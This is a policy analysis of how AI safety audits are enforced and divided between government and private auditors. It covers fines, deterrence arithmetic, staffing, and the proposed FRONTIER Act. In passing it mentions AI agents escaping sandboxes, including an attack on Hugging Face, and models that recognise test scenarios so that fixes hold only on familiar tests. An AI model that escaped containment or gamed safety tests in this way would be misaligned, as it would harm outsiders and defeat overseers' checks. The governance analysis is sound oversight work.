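Loss of a license threatens an auditor more directly, but this penalty works best when clients can hire another auditor. In 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a Colorado accounting firm, from auditing public companies after accusing it of ignoring professional standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings, and its clients had to find other auditors. If a state had approved only five AI auditors and most of them had conflicts of interest, removing one could leave a developer with no auditor. That state's supervisor would also need milder penalties, such as barring an individual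 lead auditor or making the firm repeat an audit at its own expense.

### The maximum fines

Once a competent auditor has reported that a developer broke the rules, the law has to give the developer a reason to care.

| | Illinois | California (SB 53) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
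| Who seeks or imposes it | The Attorney General, through a lawsuit | The Attorney General, through a lawsuit | The Commission |
| Failures it covers | Breaking the company's own safety framework, skipping the audit, failing to publish or report, false statements | Breaking the company's own safety framework, failing to publish or report, false statements | Breaking the Act's rules, refusing information or model access, ignoring a corrective measure |

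California's figures come from Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), and the EU's figures come from the European Commission's *Article 101* and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

California had considered much larger fines. The California State Assembly analysis shows that SB 53 originally had a maximum fine of $10 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the law with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

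### When a fine deters

Suppose a company cares only about money. Let *S* be what it saves by breaking a rule, *F* the fine, and *p* the chance that the authorities detect the violation and impose the fine. The company complies if

*p* × *F* > *S*.

This example compares two developers, one with revenue just over $500 million and one with $40 billion. Proper sandbox tests and a night shift to answer alarms would cost the smaller company $2 million a year and the larger one $20 million. The example assumes that *p* is 25%, that any fine is the maximum, and, for simplicity, that a euro is worth a dollar.

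| | Saving from breaking the rule | Expected fine in Illinois or California, first violation | Expected fine in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million company | $2 million | $250,000 | $3.75 million |
| $40 billion company | $20 million | $250,000 | $300 million |

A single state fine would be too small to make either company comply, even if detection were certain. The European fine is large enough to make both comply, and it would still deter the larger company if its chance of being caught were only 2%.

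The comparison changes if compliance means delaying a release. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%, and a repair would postpone it by a month. The delay would cost the larger company about $333 million in revenue, which is more than the expected European fine of $300 million. The smaller company would lose about $4.2 million, which is also more than its expected fine. Either company would comply only if the chance of punishment were at least about 28%. These figures somewhat overstate the incentive to break the rule, because not all lost revenue is lost profit and some customers would buy later.

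Under the state laws, the total fine depends heavily on how officials count violations. In Illinois, if each failure to answer an alarm on time were a separate violation and every one after the first counted as a later violation, the expected fine would exceed the smaller company's $2 million saving after four violations. It would take 28 to exceed the larger company's saving. The Act has no rule for counting violations, and a judge might treat a month of missed alarms as one. Fines also depend on severity, so many would fall below the maximum.

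Unlike some other violations, skipping the Illinois audit would almost certainly be detected, because the company has to publish the report. But the first fine could not exceed $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at the second assurance level to cost. A developer that considered only the fine might hire an auditor for a cheaper, more superficial review, or skip the first year's audit altogether. From the second violation, the maximum fine is $3 million, so skipping the audit could cost more than having one.

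### Consequences other than fines

Being forced to stop can cost a company far more than a fine. US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion. The criminal fine in its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department was $243.6 million, though the company also agreed to pay airlines and victims' families.

The European Commission can restrict or recall an AI model. An American judge could order a developer to stop an activity, but only after someone brought a suitable case. Illinois prohibits large developers from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers information such as ownership and contact details. The law does not list a bad audit as a reason to reject the statement, and the penalty for operating without a statement is only $1,000 a day.

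Illinois relies on publication more than any other consequence. Customers, insurers and investors can react to the redacted report. A cloud company might refuse to host agents whose developer had ignored alarms, or an insurer might exclude escapes from its coverage. These groups can act faster than a court, but they have no duty to act, and a developer with the best model may lose few customers.

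Victims cannot sue under the Illinois Act, but it leaves other laws intact, so they could still sue for negligence and use a bad audit against the developer, as in California. A court could order the developer to hand over the unredacted report, which it has to keep for years, and this may worry the company's lawyers more than a $1 million fine.

By itself, the auditor can do little beyond reporting a violation, declining to give an opinion or resigning. California requires the auditor's report to describe measures that would address each deficiency. Under AB 1405, these are the auditor's own proposals, not repairs that the company has made or promised. In Illinois, the developer can impose confidentiality rules on the auditor, and the Act does not require the auditor to warn the Attorney General about a danger that the developer refuses to fix.

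American securities law gives financial auditors a way to reach the regulator when a client won't act. An auditor that discovers a probable illegal act must tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the company does not take proper action, the auditor may have to report this to the full board. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns. A similar rule for AI would let an auditor that found a sandbox still leaking after the repair deadline report it to an official with the power to act.

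## Which checks suit government and which suit private auditors

How much of the checking a government should do itself depends on the task. When an auditor reports that a sandbox is still leaking, an official needs technical skill to decide whether to believe the report and what to do about it, though less than the auditor needed to find the leak.

### Nine industries and three steps

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, offers a way to divide checks between government and private auditors. It compares who audits what in nine fields: aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, companies' annual reports, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The paper uses EU rules for online platforms and American rules for the other fields.

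Researchers scored each field on seven factors. Four describe the industry: how uncertain its risks are, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how much the public cares, and how large and concentrated the market is. The other three describe the audit: how hard it is to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how rare the necessary skills are. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, the claims hard to verify and the information sensitive, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private parties did most of the auditing in accounting and radio devices.

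Market concentration matters because a public body can keep up more easily when it has only a few companies to audit. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds the squares of companies' percentage market shares. For AI they assumed six developers, two with 25% each and four with 12.5% each. The index is then 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, above their threshold of 1,000 for high concentration.

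They turned these findings into three steps for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. A company should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardized.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits that need no sensitive information favors private auditors.
3. Pick the type of auditor that fits: a public body, a private auditor appointed by one, a private auditor chosen by the company, or the company's own staff.

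By this logic, public bodies would have a direct role in testing AI models for critical risks, especially when testers need to look inside the model. Private auditors under public oversight would handle governance audits, most security audits and "black-box" tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

### How the reasoning holds up

Stein and colleagues describe how older industries divide the work between government and private auditors, but they did not measure whether the division improves safety. They assume that auditing works when the auditor's strengths match the demands of the audit. In their comparison, aviation ranks near the top for public involvement, even though the FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. Some of their measures are also crude. For example, they gauge public concern by counting Google News results, and their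 search on cybersecurity at nuclear plants returned 43 million results.

In 2024, estimates of the harm AI could do to outsiders ranged from low to catastrophic, so it was unclear how critical AI audits were. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that a test inside one company can damage another that had no part in it. This strengthens the case for an auditor the developer did not choose.

Dividing the work by type of audit has held up less well. The paper leaves governance and security audits mostly to the private market because other industries have standard ways of doing them. But OpenAI's failures in the summer of 2026 involved sandboxes, alarms and decisions to restart, which are matters of security and governance. An audit of sandboxes counts as critical under the paper's first step, because there is no standard test of whether a sandbox can contain hundreds of cooperating agents,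 and a report describing a flaw in a sandbox could help an attacker.

The researchers also expected legal mandates and security clearances to give public bodies better access than private ones. So far, private bodies have often had better access. METR, for example, has seen far more of Anthropic than the European Commission has, though only by invitation.

The paper does not cover what happens after an audit, including enforcement, so it does not directly address who should confirm that a repair works or who should allow a paused system to restart.

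### Five tasks

The table extends the paper's criteria to five tasks, including the two it does not cover.

| Task | Better-placed verifier | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that a required document exists | A government registry | The work is cheap, and officials learn at once who has not filed | Officials treat the document as evidence of safety |
| Auditing company controls | Private auditors assigned by a public body | Accounting and security firms already have many of the skills | The auditor sees only what the company shows it |
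| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | A government institute for weapons and cyberattacks; private specialists for the rest | Some tests require secret knowledge | The institute lacks staff or a right of access |
| Confirming that a behavioral fix works | Private specialists appointed by a public body, which adds secret scenarios of its own | The work needs speed, research skill and tests the developer has not seen | The model recognizes the tests |
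| Deciding that a paused system may restart | A public official, using the testers' evidence | Outsiders bear much of the risk and can hold an official to account | Delay or political pressure |

A government clerk with a list of companies and deadlines can confirm at almost no cost that developers have published their safety frameworks, so there is little reason for developers to pay auditors to do it. Judging whether the frameworks make sense, however, requires an expert.

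Auditing controls takes more labor, which private firms can supply. But the firms must be told to gather their own evidence, or they will repeat the mistake of Facebook's privacy assessors. The public body should also rerun some of the escape tests, since a leaking sandbox can harm people who have no contract with the developer.

Government has its clearest advantage in testing for weapons knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear warhead is dangerous, the tester has to know the correct answer, which is classified. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for this reason. Government has no such advantage in measuring how long a model can work unaided, and METR developed much of the method for doing so.

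One organization can write a test and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin School, describes four ways to develop tests: government can write them itself, work with contractors, give grants to outside groups or leave the job to AI companies. It also recommends accreditation and public tools to support a market of test developers.

Splitting the testing between private specialists and government is especially useful for checking a behavioral fix. Suppose the specialists run 250 scenarios without a failure, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.2%. The government then runs 50 secret scenarios, and the model fails three of them, or 6%. Even if the true rate were 1.2%, three or more failures in 50 would occur only about 2% of the time. The likelier explanation is that the developer's training fixed the behavior mainly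 in situations that resemble the specialists' scenarios.

Testers can estimate a failure rate, but no test can determine whether that rate is acceptable. That decision requires weighing the developer's losses from a longer pause against the harm an escape would do to outsiders. An official can do this openly and give reasons that a court can review, whereas people harmed by a private firm's decision may have nobody to appeal to, as a customer of Barclays discovered. The official would need a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, with written reasons for any extension. Otherwise, a pause could drag on because nobody wanted to sign the order ending it.

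### Staff, pay and cost

AI institutes are small next to the regulators of nuclear power and aviation.

| Body | Capacity |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024, under its former name |
| EU AI Office | About 40 safety staff out of 140 (2026), plus a €9 million tender for technical help (2025) |
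| METR | A philanthropic grant of about $17 million (2024) |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 staff and more than $900 million a year (2024), for 94 power reactors and other nuclear sites |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | About 6,500 staff in flight standards and aircraft certification (2021) |

AI evaluators have no licensing system, so there is no reliable count of how many are qualified. More than 200 people signed the evaluators' letter in September, but some were researchers who do not evaluate models for a living. Tech Policy Press describes the supply of AI auditors as far below demand.

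Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. One of their methods was to scale the staff of older regulators by industry revenue. They estimated that the FAA has about 29 people doing audit work for every $1 billion of revenue from commercial aircraft. The same ratio would give 720 people for the US AI industry, whose 2024 revenue they put at $25 billion. The ratio for medical devices would give about 160.

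The researchers concede that this is a rough guide. If AI revenue rose to $100 billion, the FAA's ratio would imply a staff of 2,900, even if the same few developers were selling the same few models to more customers. The number of new models and the difficulty of testing them are better guides to the workload.

The researchers also surveyed 11 practitioners from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits. In 2024, the practitioners estimated that within one to three years, if the risks proved high, having experts attack a single model could take 10 to 100 people for a month. Documenting a company's quality management would take one to three people for two to eight weeks.

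Suppose five developers each release six flagship models a year. Expert attacks on all 30 would take 300 to 3,000 person-months, or a year's work for 25 to 250 full-time employees. Even at the low end, this one kind of test would occupy more than half of the AI Office's safety staff. The high end is probably avoidable, because testers can reuse tools and do less when a new model differs little from the last one.

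Governments would find it harder to recruit such a team than to pay for it. At $300,000 per person, including salary, benefits and equipment, 200 inspectors would cost $60 million a year, or $12 million per developer if five developers shared the cost through a levy. Two private audits a year of each developer at the second AI Assurance Level would cost about $10 million in total, but they would not include full testing of every new model, and the government would still have to supervise the auditors.

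Governments pay technical staff far less than AI developers do. In 2025, the UK institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, and the ordinary US federal pay scale topped out just below $200,000. Anthropic has advertised research jobs that pay more than $300,000, not counting shares. Some people will accept less for public service or for early access to unreleased models, but a regulator that needs 200 technical staff can't rely on finding enough of them. Congress exempted federal bank regulators from the ordinary pay scale in 1989 and could do the same for AI inspectors. Private auditors can pay more from the start, but they also lose staff to the developers they audit.

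### Clearances and duplicate audits

A top-secret clearance in the United States can take more than six months to get and is normally open only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. Stein and colleagues suggest requiring clearances for auditors who look inside highly capable models. Requiring them for every sandbox inspection would shrink the already small pool of available inspectors. A regulator could instead keep a small cleared team for weapons and intelligence matters and let other inspectors work on the developer's premises under ordinary confidentiality rules.

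Several governments may also want to check the same developer. It could face a yearly audit in Illinois, an evaluation by the European Commission and, if Congress acts, a federal assessment. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, doubts that an international system can work before the United States has a domestic one.

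Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, device makers can avoid repeated audits by having a private organization, recognized by the participating regulators, conduct one audit for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The FDA accepts the report in place of its own routine inspection, but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a particular problem or needs to check that a company has corrected a violation. AI regulators could similarly share routine audits of company controls and follow up on serious findings themselves.

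Some duplication is still worth paying for, because a second auditor with a different method may find what the first one missed.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for dividing the work is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. It would create an under secretary for AI security at the Department of Commerce to write minimum rules for safety frameworks and license private verifiers.

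Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor would not need a license. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally. The organization would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

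The bill covers corrections in more detail than the Illinois law does. After receiving an IVO's report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding or check that the developer made the corrections. If new information undermines an earlier conclusion, the IVO must report this within seven days.

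The weak point is the phrase "intends to take," which could let an IVO call a developer's promised repair adequate before it was made. The under secretary would then have to order a follow-up or wait for the next regular report. The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for failing to respond, but it does not make ignoring a recommendation a violation in itself. Whether developers must act on a recommendation would depend largely on rules the bill tells the under secretary to write on when corrective action is mandatory.

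The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also have private verifiers make a partly political judgment. It defines adequate mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can test a sandbox, but deciding how much medical progress would justify a small chance of disaster is closer to a legislator's job.

An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. It would have broad protection from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The protection might draw firms into the market, but it removes one of the main penalties for a careless report.

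The government would keep the power to stop work. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. The order would have to state the criteria for lifting it, and the secretary would decide whether to lift it. A developer that had paused voluntarily, as OpenAI did, could still decide for itself to restart unless the risk met that standard. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

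Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The original text would have stopped states from adding their own audit duties. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan released a summary on November 19 under which more protective state laws would survive, but that the new text was not yet public at the end of the month. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes, but Trump could veto a new version.

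### Four positions

Trump favors "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and the White House Accord follows that approach. One argument for voluntary assessment, from O'Shaughnessy, is that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Anthropic gave METR broad access under a voluntary agreement. Voluntary assessment fails when a repair would delay something the developer badly wants to do.

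Hadfield, Clark, Fathom and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want government to set the goal and license private auditors, who would compete on methods. AP reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Testing methods go out of date quickly, and a licensed firm can replace an outdated one without waiting for a legislature. The scheme fails when officials cannot tell a careful audit from a lenient one, or have licensed so few firms that they are afraid to remove any.

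Hungary and the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders both want some form of direct public inspection. Stein and colleagues support direct public involvement for the most critical model tests. A government inspector can demand evidence without worrying about the next contract, and the California experiment with workplace inspections shows that inspections can reduce harm. Public inspection fails if the government cannot hire people who understand the systems, or if its leaders do not want to enforce the law.

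Under **public assignment with backchecks**, a public body assigns private auditors, pays them from a common fund and repeats some of their tests. California's November report suggests that the state consider the first of these steps, assigning auditors. The approach has the best evidence on auditors' honesty, from the experiment in Gujarat, and needs fewer public experts than full inspection. It fails if there are too few auditors without ties to the developer.
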